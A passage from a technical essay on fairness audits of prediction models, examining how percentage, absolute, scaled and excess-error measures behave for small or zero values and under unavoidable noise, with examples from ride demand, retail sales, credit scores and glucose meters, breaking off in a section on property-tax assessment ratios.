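Model 2 has the same average error in every group, but its errors vary much more across units than model 1's. Only a fifth of model 1's variance is between groups, so equalizing the group averages would leave most of the variance in place.

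Speicher and colleagues found the same pattern with their entropy index on data about incomes and reoffending. Existing methods removed differences between groups, but those differences could be a small fraction of the total, and differences within groups sometimes grew enough to make the total worse. Whether this matters depends on the audit's purpose. A regulator enforcing a law against racial discrimination may care mainly about the between-group part, while a city that has to give every district a decent forecast should care about the total.

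The split also depends on where the boundaries are. Suppose a city has four districts of equal size, and the model's error is 10 in both western districts and 30 in both eastern ones. Dividing the city into west and east gives a between-group variance of 100. Dividing it into north and south gives zero, because each half contains one western and one eastern district. Splitting existing groups further never lowers the between-group part, which equals the total when every unit is its own group.

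Geographers call this dependence on boundaries the modifiable areal unit problem. In *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) describe a measure by Xie and colleagues that reduces the problem by averaging the variance of a model's performance over many divisions of the map. They object that the measure is sensitive to an uneven spread of data, and that a model may do badly in a region because of noisy records or too few local examples, which they don't regard as unfairness. A resident of that region might still consider the lack of examples unfair, since the city could have collected more data there.

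## Values near zero

Many units have true values at or near zero. A patient may have no medical bills in a year, and an outlying zone may have no ride requests on most nights. Such units can be the majority in product demand data. *SPADE-S* (2025) describes one set of about 700 million demand series in which 63.7% had no demand over 52 weeks, and another of about 100 million in which 90% had none.

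In the table, the forecast for each of five zones is 1 ride too high. True values below 1 can be averages over many nights.

| True value | Forecast | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 10,000% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

Absolute error stays defined, but it does not adjust for the unit's size. An auditor who accepts any forecast within 10 rides would accept a forecast of 10 for a zone that averages 0.1 requests a night, even though that is 100 times the average.

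For a fixed error, percentage error grows without limit as the true value approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero. The same happens with any scaling exponent above 0, although smaller exponents slow the growth. If the true value is 0.01 and the error is 1, dividing the error by the true value gives 100, while dividing it by the square root of the true value gives 10.

One small unit can dominate the variance of percentage errors, as the unit worth 4 did for predictor A. Its influence grows without limit as its true value approaches zero. Suppose forecasts for 99 zones are each 10% too high, and the hundredth zone has a true value of 0.1 and a forecast of 1.1. The variance is 0.97. If that zone's true value were 0.05 and its forecast were still 1 too high, the variance would be 3.9.

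Absolute error has a further weakness when an auditor scores single nights. Suppose a zone has one request on 40% of nights and none on the rest. Always forecasting 0 gives an MAE of 0.4, while forecasting the true mean of 0.4 gives an MAE of 0.48. A company that chose its model by MAE would never send a driver there. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends squared error for such data because forecasting the mean minimises it. In this example, the RMSE is 0.63 for the zero forecast and 0.49 for the mean.

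### Why a scale-free measure fails at zero

No formula that uses only the prediction and the true value can be independent of scale, as percentage error is, and still work when the true value is zero.

Let *d*(*ŷ*, *y*) be the score for a prediction *ŷ* and a true value *y*. The measure is scale-free if multiplying both numbers by the same positive constant *c* never changes the score, so that *d*(*cŷ*, *cy*) = *d*(*ŷ*, *y*). Now take a true value of zero and any two positive predictions, *a* and *b*, and let *c* = *b*/*a*. Then

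*d*(*a*, 0) = *d*(*ca*, *c* × 0) = *d*(*b*, 0)

When the actual value is zero, every over-prediction therefore gets the same score, if it can be scored at all. A forecast of 1 ride counts as just as bad as a forecast of 1,000.

Several proposed replacements for percentage error have this limit. The log ratio is infinite for both forecasts. The mean arctangent absolute percentage error, which takes the arctangent of each percentage error to keep it finite, gives both about 1.57. *Measuring forecasting performance* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Svetunkov, 2016) also objects that this measure is undefined when the forecast and the true value are both zero, and that its scores are in radians. *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality* (Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen) asks why not divide by the larger of the prediction and the true value. When the true value is zero, that would give every positive forecast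 an error of 100%.

To distinguish between the two forecasts, a measure has to use another quantity, such as a constant, a threshold, past data or the values of other units. The choice of that quantity largely determines how the smallest units score. The measure can still give the same result in dollars and cents if the added quantity is also an amount of money and is converted with the rest of the data.

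### Testing the repairs

The table shows the results of six common repairs for forecasts that are 1 too high when the true value is 0 or 0.1, and for a forecast that is 1,000 too high when the true value is 0.

| Measure | True 0, forecast 1 | True 0, forecast 1,000 | True 0.1, forecast 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage error, for comparison | undefined | undefined | 1,000% |
| Dropping true values below 1 | no score | no score | no score |
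| Adding 1 to the denominator | 100% | 100,000% | 91% |
| Symmetric percentage error | 200% | 200% | 167% |
| Log error, ln(1 + *ŷ*) − ln(1 + *y*) | 0.69 | 6.91 | 0.65 |
| Scaled error, if past values changed by 0.5 on average | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Dividing by a group average of 10 | 10% | 10,000% | 10% |

Dropping small values and using the symmetric percentage error both fail to distinguish between the forecasts of 1 and 1,000. The other four repairs distinguish between them, but each has its own problems.

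### Dropping the zeros

Excluding series for which MAPE is undefined can remove the most informative cases. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated data. One of its eight processes produced intermittent series, in which demand is zero in some periods. Every series from that process contained a zero, so MAPE was undefined for all of them. The MAPE comparison therefore excluded the process on which the error measures disagreed most.

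Dropping only the individual zeros keeps the unit in the audit but makes a correct predictor look wrong. Suppose requests arrive independently at a steady rate, so that nightly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the model always forecasts the true mean λ. The auditor scores only nights with at least one request. The mean percentage error (MPE) is then expected to be

λ × E[1/*Y* | *Y* ≥ 1] − 1

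where *Y* is the number of requests.

| True mean and forecast | Nights dropped | Average count on remaining nights | MPE | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.27 | −56% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.58 | −23% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.31 | +15% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.07 | +32% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0% | 100 | +1% | 1.00 |

Two biases push the MPE in opposite directions. In the quietest zone, every remaining night has at least one request, so a forecast of 0.5 is too low on all of them. In a zone that averages 4 requests, few nights drop out, but low counts push the MPE up, as low rolls did in the die example. The two biases cancel at a mean of about 1.5 requests.

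The forecasts for the zones averaging 0.5 and 4 requests are both exactly right on average, but an auditor who compared them would find a gap of 88 percentage points and might conclude that the model forecasts the quieter zone poorly. Acting on that conclusion would make the forecasts worse. In the quietest zone, forecasting 1 ride every night gives a MAPE of 12% on nights with at least one request, compared with 56% for the correct forecast, so a company that tuned its model to lower MAPE would send twice as many drivers as the zone needs.

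Switching to the ratio of totals doesn't help if the auditor has already removed the zeros, as the last column shows. With the zeros included, the ratio approaches 1 in every zone as the number of nights grows.

An auditor who must exclude some units can do so more safely using information from before the forecast, such as last year's average demand. This doesn't distort the scores of the remaining units, but it still leaves the quietest zones unaudited. The auditor can instead average each zone's requests over many nights before dividing. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) similarly compares forecasts with the mean of the demand process instead of single counts. Outside a simulation, the auditor has to estimate that mean, which can take months of data for a very quiet zone.

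### Adding a constant

Adding 1 to the denominator keeps percentage error defined when the actual value is zero, but it can also hide poor forecasts for units with small values. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used this version of MAPE in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features of Ride-sourcing Services with Fusion Convolutional Network* to compare forecasts of ride requests in Chengdu, China. They divided the city into 256 regions and forecast each region's requests in ten-minute intervals.

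One model forecast much worse in a region with very little demand than in a busy one by normalised RMSE (118% against 9%), but much better by modified MAPE (1.8% against 17.9%). Always forecasting zero would give a normalised RMSE of 100%, so by squared error the model did worse than that in the quiet region. When a region has no requests in most intervals, any forecast close to zero gets a modified percentage error close to zero in those intervals, and they dominate the average because so few intervals have passengers.

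The same effect made forecasts appear to improve when Xiao and colleagues divided the city into 4,096 smaller regions. The modified MAPE fell from 22.4% to 5.8%, probably because many more regions had no requests. The error weighted by each region's demand rose from 22.1% to 37.2%.

They prefer the weighted version because a ride company should prioritize busy regions. That makes sense for the company's efficiency, but not for an audit that treats each region equally. The 200 regions where demand looked random made up 78% of the map but 19% of the demand, so weighting by demand gives these regions about a fifth of the influence on the result.

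### Taking log(1 + *y*)

The log error also adds 1, but to both the prediction and the true value, before taking the logarithm of their ratio. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, forecasting contests have used it for restaurant visitors and store sales. The added 1 is in the same unit as the data, so the result depends on that unit.

Suppose a model predicts $1,000 in medical costs for a patient who has none, and $20,000 for a patient whose costs are $10,000.

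| Unit of the data | Log error, true $0, predicted $1,000 | Log error, true $10,000, predicted $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 6.91 | 0.69 |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Millions of dollars | 0.0010 | 0.0099 |

The healthy patient's error is ten times as large as the other patient's in dollars, nearly the same in thousands of dollars, and a tenth as large in millions. An analyst could therefore change which patient has the larger error by changing the units. Adding 1 to the denominator of a percentage error causes the same problem.

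The remedy is to state the constant as an amount, such as $1,000, and convert it whenever the unit changes. The analyst then has to justify that amount in terms of medical costs. For counts, a constant of 1 has a more natural meaning, such as one ride or one patient, but it may still be the wrong choice.

### The symmetric MAPE

The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) averages

2|*ŷ* − *y*| / (*ŷ* + *y*)

for positive values. It is always defined unless the prediction and the true value are both zero, in which case analysts usually set it to zero by hand. When the true value is zero, every positive forecast scores 200%, as the limit result requires. Kolassa adds that for counts the best forecast under sMAPE is always a whole number, and that it is zero if the true value is zero often enough.

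For a zone with Poisson demand averaging 0.5 requests a night, the correct forecast of 0.5 has an expected sMAPE of 153%, while always forecasting 0 gives 79%. This is because 61% of nights have no requests, and on those nights a forecast of 0 gets a perfect score while a forecast of 0.5 gets the worst possible score, despite being off by only half a request.

Hyndman (2025), in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, recounts that Scott Armstrong had pointed out forty years earlier that MAPE penalizes high forecasts more heavily than low ones. Forecasters then introduced several versions of sMAPE to remove this asymmetry. Some versions lack absolute values in the denominator, and a blog post with the same title shows that their scores have no upper limit, although some of the original papers claimed there was one. For example, a true value of 1 and a forecast of −0.9 give a score of 3,800%.

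*Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) proposes a modified version, msMAPE, for series that contain many zeros or very large values. An earlier measure with the same abbreviation, which *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* credits to Suilin, adds 0.1 to the sum of the forecast and true value and raises any result below 0.6 to 0.6. When the true value is zero, a forecast of 0.1 scores 33% instead of 200%, which is an improvement. But forecasts of 1 and 1,000 score 182% and almost exactly 200%, so the measure barely separates them. The floor of 0.6 also has to suit the data, because it is tiny for a series that reaches 1,000 and large for one that never exceeds 1.

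In *Know Your Errors!*, Kolassa (2025) responds to Smyl by calling for simulations of how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations. This seems right, because the preference for zero forecasts is much easier to see in a worked example than in the formula.

Bower (2025) argues in *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry* that other factors influence forecasters' behaviour far more than asymmetric measures do. That may be true of people, who know that a shop needs stock. The argument is less reassuring when software trains or selects a model automatically, because the software uses only the score.

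### Scaling by past changes

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, propose dividing each error by how much the unit's value used to change from one period to the next:

scaled error = |*ŷ* − *y*| / average of past |*yₜ* − *yₜ₋₁*|

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the absolute size of each forecast error by the average past error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous value, then averages the results. A MASE below 1 means the model's errors are smaller on average than the naive forecast's were. Hyndman and Koehler tested a range of measures on three real series: one from a forecasting contest, Disney's monthly stock returns and sales of a lubricant. MASE was the only measure that never gave an infinite or undefined result.

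MASE divides the error by the unit's average past change. It therefore works when the true value is zero, but it fails if the unit's value never changed in the past, as with a product that had no sales for a year. It is also unstable for units with almost no activity. If a zone had a single ride request in the middle of 100 nights, its average change was 2/99, or about 0.02, so an error of 1 request scores 49.5. In a busy zone where demand usually changes by 50 requests, an error of 50 scores 1. An average across zones can therefore depend on a few zones with almost no activity, as it can with MAPE.

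Dividing by past changes can also mislead when demand in a zone suddenly becomes much larger, because the denominator still reflects the old level and ordinary errors look very large. Because the denominator for each zone is fixed in advance, the best forecast is still the median, which is 0 for any zone with no requests on most nights.

### Dividing by a group total

The weighted MAPE divides by a group's total true value, so it is defined as long as at least one unit in the group is above zero. How much an error in a unit with a low true value counts therefore depends on the other units in its group. In the table of repairs, an error of 1 ride counts as 10% because the group average is 10 rides. If the zone belonged to a group averaging 1,000 rides, the same error would count as 0.1%.

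This makes the measure more useful for comparing groups than for protecting individual units. When an auditor reports a group of quiet zones separately, its errors still show because they are divided by the group's own small total. But a quiet zone's errors barely affect the result for a mostly busy group. A group made up entirely of quiet zones can also have a total of zero on some nights, so the auditor should add up several weeks before dividing.

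### A fixed limit below, a percentage above

Another approach is to use absolute error for small values and percentage error for large ones. *In vitro diagnostic test systems* (ISO 15197, 2013), the international standard for home glucose meters, does this. It requires 95% of a meter's readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the true glucose level when that level is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it when the level is 100 mg/dL or above.

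The two limits meet at the threshold because 15% of 100 is 15. If the rule allowed only 10 mg/dL below the threshold, a meter that read 12 too high would fail at a true level of 99 and pass at 100, although the patient's situation would be practically the same. Because the limits meet, a single formula covers both parts of the rule:

|*ŷ* − *y*| / max(*y*, 100) ≤ 0.15

This is percentage error with a minimum denominator. The minimum is an amount of glucose, so it converts along with the readings. In mmol/L, the other common unit, the limits are 0.83 mmol/L for concentrations below 5.55 mmol/L and 15% for those above, and the choice of unit doesn't change whether a meter passes.

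The rule treats harm as depending on the absolute error at low levels and on the percentage error at high levels. It also treats readings that are too high and too low as equally harmful, which is questionable for glucose. Doctors commonly regard levels below 70 mg/dL as low, so a reading of 75 for a true level of 60 could lead someone to leave low blood sugar untreated, even though it is within the limit. A reading of 45 is equally far off but would at least prompt them to eat. The standard partly addresses this with a second test, which requires 99% of readings to fall in the two lowest-risk zones of a chart that classifies pairs of true and measured values by clinical risk.

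ISO explains in its introduction that it set the limits by weighing desirable goals against what existing meters could achieve. A 15% error may therefore still be harmful, and the limit may change as meters improve. ISO (2013) announced stricter accuracy requirements than the 2003 edition, particularly above 75 mg/dL.

The 2013 edition is still current. ISO last confirmed it in 2018 and now lists it for revision. ISO opened a ballot on a committee draft of the new edition, *In vitro diagnostic test systems* (2026), on 14 January 2026, and the draft reached a later point in the committee stage on 12 March.

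A city could use the same kind of rule for ride forecasts, with a floor of, say, 10 rides. For a true value of 0, forecasts of 1 and 1,000 would then have errors of 10% and 10,000%, and a forecast of 1.1 for a true value of 0.1 would also have an error of 10%. Forecasters would still have an incentive to forecast zero for zones with no requests on most nights, because below the floor the measure is absolute error divided by 10.

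The choice of floor matters most when one group is mostly below it and another mostly above. Suppose a city sets the floor at 10 requests and accepts errors of up to 15%. A forecast can then miss by 15 requests in zones with 100 requests each, and by 1.5 requests, or 75% of demand, in zones with 2 requests each. Whether this is fair depends on how much harm a shortage of 1.5 drivers does in a quiet zone, which may be a great deal if the city has no other drivers nearby.

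## Unavoidable noise: why the best possible predictor can fail every parity test

A dispatcher who knew the exact average number of rides requested in each zone would still be wrong on most nights, because the actual number varies by chance. *Unavoidable noise* is the error that remains even with the best predictor the available information allows. It usually depends on the size of the unit, so two units can have very different errors even when nobody could improve either forecast.

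For Poisson counts, the variance equals the mean. The table shows the expected error of a perfect forecast, one that always gives the true mean.

| True mean | Expected absolute error | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 4 | 1.56 | 39% |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8% |
| 2,500 | 39.9 | 1.6% |

In all four zones, the median count equals the mean, so no constant forecast has a lower MAE than the mean. Yet the busiest zone has the largest absolute error, and the quietest has the largest percentage error. The forecast also fails the test of even spread, because its absolute errors have a variance of about 257 across the zones. The errors are nearly equal only when scaled with an exponent of 0.5.

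A company could equalise the errors only by making some of its forecasts worse. It would have to forecast about 44 requests every night in the zone that averages 4 to give that zone the same absolute error as the busiest zone. To equalise the percentage errors instead, it would have to set the busiest zone's forecast about 977 above or below its mean of 2,500.

The perfect forecast does pass tests for systematic over- or under-prediction, since its mean signed error is zero in every zone. Adding up more nights reduces the noise relative to the total. Over 100 nights, the zone that averages 4 requests has an expected total of 400 and an expected absolute error of about 16, or 4%. Auditors of house prices can rarely do this because most houses sell only once in the period they study.

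Not all noise follows the Poisson pattern. If noise grew in proportion to the true value, a perfect predictor would pass the percentage test and fail the absolute one.

### The naïve scaling trap

Blue Yonder warns managers against blaming forecasts for differences in error that come only from how fast products sell. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) call this mistake the "naïve scaling trap" in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*.

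They demonstrate this with sales data from the M5 competition, a public forecasting contest. They worked backwards from the sales to construct a forecast where actual sales followed a Poisson distribution around each predicted value. The forecast was therefore equally good in every department, but the usual error measures still differed widely between departments.

| Department | Average daily sales per product and store | MAE | Weighted MAPE |
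|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 37% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 77% |

An analyst using MAE would try to improve the food forecasts, and one using weighted MAPE would try to improve the hobby forecasts, but neither set of forecasts can be improved.

Tichy and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting forecasts into narrow bands of predicted value. The lowest achievable error is nearly the same for every forecast in a band, so the analyst can compare it directly with the model's actual error.

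Sorting by actual value would make even the best possible forecast look biased. Suppose a zone averages 4 requests a night and the forecast is always 4. The forecast will be too low on the roughly 5% of nights with 8 or more requests, and too high on the roughly 9% with 0 or 1. An auditor who put these nights in separate bands would find large errors in both, but only because the nights were grouped by their outcomes. Tichy and colleagues call this hindsight selection bias. Sorting by predicted value keeps all the nights together, and their errors cancel on average.

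### Grading imperfect forecasts

Real forecasts rarely reach the Poisson limit, so Tichy and colleagues also define grades from "perfect" to "unacceptable". When the predicted value is 10, a variance of 10 is perfect, 26 is good and 136 is unacceptable. To carry the grades over to other predicted values μ, they use the formula

variance = μ + *f*μ^1.5

where a larger *f* means a worse grade. An exponent of 1 would suit extra errors that are independent of each other. An exponent of 2 would suit errors that all move together, for example because more people than expected visited the shop. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, and the errors of several real models followed it closely.

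The exponent has a large effect on the grades. A "good" forecast of 100 can have a standard deviation of about 16 with an exponent of 1, 25 with 1.5 and 41 with 2. The Poisson distribution sets only the limit on accuracy, so an analyst still has to choose a scale to decide which imperfect forecasts of small and large units are equally good. Real models tend to follow the 1.5 pattern, which shows how errors usually grow but doesn't establish how large an error should be acceptable for each unit.

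Grading reversed the order of two departments in an M5 forecast made with LightGBM, a machine-learning program. Foods 3 had a lower weighted MAPE than Household 1 (57% compared with 66%), but Household 1 got the better grade (76% compared with 65%).

Hobbies 2 shows a weakness of sorting by predicted value. Its forecasts were about 14% too low in total, which moved its products into lower bands with more lenient limits. It got a "good" grade of 64% for noise but only 46% for bias. Tichy and colleagues therefore advise always reading the two grades together. This matters even more in a fairness audit, where a group whose values the model underpredicts could otherwise appear well served.

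They also graded next-day forecasts for Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, using more than 250 million combinations of product, store and day.

| Product group | MAE | Weighted MAPE | Grade for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | 1.72 | 37% | 89% |
| Food stored at room temperature | 1.01 | 58% | 80% |
| Non-food | 0.50 | 75% | 79% |

Most of the difference in weighted MAPE arose because fresh food sold about seven times as fast as non-food items. Among products predicted to sell 1 to 10 units a day, forecasts for fresh food were still slightly better.

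The results provide little evidence about the slowest products. Tichy and colleagues excluded predictions below 0.1 sales a day, and at very low values their grades are too close together to separate good models from bad ones. The Poisson limit is also only approximate. Customers who buy several of the same item make sales more variable, while empty shelves hide demand and make sales less variable. Tichy and colleagues consider the Poisson distribution clearly unsuitable for bathroom tiles, which hardly anyone buys singly.

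All five authors worked for Blue Yonder, which supplied the Sainsbury's forecasts and has filed patent applications related to the paper. A forecasting vendor benefits when customers accept that the remaining errors are unavoidable, and the paper advises refusing requests for substantial improvement when a forecast is close to the limit. Anyone can check the Poisson calculations and repeat the M5 analysis, but not the Sainsbury's results.

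### Judging excess error

Auditors outside retail can also compare units or groups by *excess error*, which is the achieved error minus, or divided by, the lowest achievable error. Machine-learning researchers often call the difference *regret*.

| | Quiet zone | Busy zone |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 4 | 2,500 |
| Lowest achievable MAE | 1.56 | 39.9 |
| Model's MAE | 2.0 | 60 |
| Model's MAE as a share of the mean | 50% | 2.4% |
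| Excess by subtraction | 0.44 | 20.1 |
| Excess by division | 1.28 | 1.50 |

The quiet zone has by far the larger percentage error, but the model's error there is closer to the lowest achievable error, whether we subtract that limit or divide by it. However, the excess of 0.44 rides is 11% of the quiet zone's demand, while the excess of 20.1 rides is only 0.8% of the busy zone's. We therefore still have to choose whether to compare the excess in rides or in percent. Dividing by the lowest achievable error is also unreliable when that error is close to zero, just as percentage error is unreliable when the true value is close to zero.

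Subtraction works most cleanly with squared error. If *m* is the true mean, σ² is the noise variance and *f* is the prediction, then

expected squared error = σ² + (*m* − *f*)²

Subtracting σ² from the expected squared error leaves the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. If a forecast is 2 requests above the mean, the excess squared error is 4 both in a zone averaging 4 requests and in one averaging 2,500. The excess absolute error is 0.83 in the first zone but only 0.03 in the second, because a shift of 2 requests makes little difference when demand varies by about 50.

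*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to criticise training a regression model to minimise the worst group's mean squared error. The group with the noisiest outcomes can dominate such training even if the model already predicts that group as well as possible. Minimising the worst group's regret avoids this, and the paper's method can minimise either error or regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an example in which one group has no noise and the other has a lot. The model with the lowest worst-group error has a worst-group regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the model chosen by regret.

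### Measuring progress from a baseline

Regret can still treat groups very differently when one is much easier to predict than the other. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, therefore measure how much of the achievable improvement each group receives:

relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a simple prediction, such as the average for everyone. A score of 0 means the model is no better than the baseline for that group, and 1 means it is as good as possible. With squared error and each group's own average as the baseline, the score is the group's R² divided by the highest R² achievable for that group. Dividing by this maximum corrects for the differences in predictability that make ordinary R² misleading.

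Han and colleagues predicted the logarithm of full-time workers' incomes in each US state from one characteristic at a time, such as age or education. They made 400 comparisons, either between men and women or between white and non-white workers. The two groups' achievable improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of these comparisons.

In North Dakota, knowing workers' ages could reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. The model that minimised the worst regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but it raised the error for white workers above the baseline by 74% of their possible improvement. Maximising the lower of the two relative improvements gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

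But the first model is not obviously unfair. If the achievable improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the first model leaves both groups about 1.8 units short of their best, while the second leaves white workers 0.4 units short and non-white workers 4.3. The dispute over absolute and relative differences remains, but it now concerns excess errors instead of total errors. Han and colleagues accept that no criterion is best in every setting. Still, their criterion guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models.

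All of these measures require an estimate of the lowest achievable error, which is hard to obtain for small groups. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) estimated it for yes/no medical predictions by training several kinds of model on each group and testing them on patients left out of training. An estimate that is too high hides some of the group's excess error, so they subtracted a margin for uncertainty. For 123 patients in Switzerland, this lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027. A model with an error of 0.237 would appear to have almost no excess error by the first estimate and a great deal by the second. When the features differed between hospitals, their method did worse than its competitors on these heart-disease data, and they say a likely reason is that the estimates for the smallest hospitals were unreliable.

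### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide excess error further, so that an auditor can see what would reduce it. They imagine training the same kind of model many times on different samples of data. A group's mean squared error is then the sum of three parts:

- noise, the error of the best possible prediction from the available features;
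- bias, the squared distance between that best prediction and the average prediction of the trained models;
- variance, how much the trained models' predictions differ from one another.

Bias here does not mean the mean signed error, and variance does not mean the spread of errors across units. A large bias for one group suggests that the model is too simple to fit that group, and a large variance suggests too few training examples. Only measuring additional features can reduce the noise.

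The difference between two groups' errors is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, which can partly cancel. Suppose group *a* has a noise of 100, a bias of 20 and a variance of 10, while group *b* has 60, 30 and 70. Their total errors are 130 and 160, a difference of 30. But their excess errors (bias plus variance) are 30 and 100, a difference of 70, so comparing the totals understates how much more the model could improve for group *b*.

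Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different noise, no model can give them equal expected error without new information or extra bias or variance. They object to adding bias or variance to equalise error, particularly in medicine, where a less accurate prediction can harm a patient.

### Whose fault is the noise?

The amount of unavoidable error depends on what data is collected, so subtracting it can hide poor measurement of one group. Suppose a city inspects the interiors of homes in the west but not in the east. With this data, the lowest possible MAE is $20,000 in the west and $35,000 in the east, where the data don't distinguish a renovated home from a run-down one. If the city's model has MAEs of $21,000 and $36,000, the excess is $1,000 in both areas, and an audit that compares only the excess finds no disparity. But if inspections would lower the eastern minimum to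 $20,000 too, $16,000 of the model's error in the east is avoidable.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found a similar problem in US credit scores, which predict loan default. The scores were 7–9% less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, measured by how well they separated later defaulters from everyone else. Training a separate model for each group, or giving disadvantaged groups more weight, hardly reduced the gap. The existing models' excess error was therefore probably similar across groups, and an audit based on it might have found little wrong.

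About half the gap came from differences in the credit files, some of which covered only a few loans or a few years. Blattner and Nelson attribute the rest to differences in how defaults are reported and in how predictable default is. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. They also note that the problem can perpetuate itself, because people who can't get loans don't build the records that would make their scores more accurate.

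*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) likewise calls this kind of uncertainty irreducible only "at a point in time" and warns that it may be higher for groups that earlier decisions excluded.

Measurement error can affect groups differently even when it is the same for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) describes a regression in which such error in a feature makes the model give that feature less weight, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. The smaller group's values are further from that average, so its predictions are too low.

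Excess error is still useful for judging how well a developer used the available data. A developer working from thin credit files can't fill them in, and penalising the developer for the whole gap in error would encourage levelling down. But the lender or agency that decides what data to collect can't use that defence. An auditor should therefore also report the total error, which is what people experience.

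The objection is also weaker for some kinds of noise. Tichy and colleagues argue that personal data about shoppers would hardly improve sales forecasts unless it showed almost for certain who would buy each product. Most of the noise in their example comes from individual choices rather than missing records about one group. But a ride company could remove some of this kind of noise by taking bookings in advance.

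### Testing whether the noise is avoidable

One test is to train the model on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues fit the curve

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ

where *n* is the number of training examples and δ is the level at which the error would settle with unlimited data. If the gap shrinks as *n* grows, some of it came from too little data. If it settles above zero, the remaining gap comes from noise or from a model that doesn't fit one group well.

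"Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?" reports a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women when predicting ratings from review text. Its learning curves suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender could close this gap completely. In predicting whether people earned more than $50,000, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced by 40% the gap between men and women in the share of high earners missed. But the curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. These projections are uncertain because δ, the error that remains with unlimited data, is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

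More samples of the same kind can't reduce noise, so the other test is to add features. To choose them, Chen and colleagues look for clusters of people in which the groups' errors differ most. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. They suggest that more detailed job categories might help. Since new features are expensive to collect, they advise estimating a feature's value before collecting it on a large scale. The city in the earlier example could inspect a few hundred eastern homes and check whether the valuations improved.

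A new feature can make predictions worse at first, because a model trained on few examples may learn a false pattern from it. This problem disappears with enough data. Konti and colleagues prove that recording more tests for the same patients can never raise the lowest achievable error, as long as the model can ignore the extra results. Adding features can therefore show that some of the noise was avoidable, but if they don't help, other features that nobody has tried still might.

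## Low values predicted too high, high values too low: the property tax tests

Property tax assessors predict the market value of every home in their area, and each owner's tax depends on the prediction. To check their work, assessors calculate the *assessment ratio* for homes that have sold, which is the assessed value divided by the sale price. This is the prediction-to-actual ratio *ŷ* / *y*, with the sale price as the true value.

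Ratios suit this purpose because the tax is proportional to the assessed value. If a home is worth *S* and assessed at *A*, the bill at tax rate *t* is *tA*. The effective tax rate, which is the bill as a share of the home's worth, is *t* × *A*/*S*, so homes with the same *A*/*S* have the same effective tax rate.

The ratios don't have to equal 1 for the tax to be divided fairly. Suppose an assessor values every home at 80% of its price. The town can collect the same revenue by raising its tax rate from 1% to 1.25%, and every owner then pays what they would have paid with perfect assessments, even though the MAPE is 20%. Tests of uniformity therefore compare each ratio with the typical ratio in the area instead of with 1.

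*Vertical equity* means that ratios do not rise or fall systematically with value. Assessments are *regressive* if cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones, and *progressive* if the reverse is true. Both patterns count as errors because, unlike a progressive income tax, which charges the rich a higher rate on purpose, an assessor is supposed to apply one standard to every home.

### Five measures of uniformity

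The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), a professional body for government assessors, publishes the guidelines that many US states follow. The latest draft, *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), lists many measures of how widely the ratios vary and several of vertical equity. To measure how widely the ratios vary, it recommends the first measure below. In the formulas below, *r* = *A*/*S* is a home's ratio, *M* is the median ratio and *n* is the number of sales.

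The *coefficient of dispersion* (COD) is the average distance between the ratios and their median, as a percentage of the median:

COD = 100 × (1/*n*) × Σ |*rᵢ* − *M*| / *M*

The draft's usual COD range for houses is 5 to 15. A lower figure may be a sign of "sales chasing", in which assessors change the values of homes that have just sold to match their prices. The ratios then look excellent, although the assessments of unsold homes are no better than before. Like the variance of per-unit error, the COD doesn't show whether the cheap or the expensive homes have the high ratios.

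The *price-related differential* (PRD) divides the average of the ratios by the ratio of the totals:

PRD = mean of *rᵢ* / (Σ*Aᵢ* / Σ*Sᵢ*)

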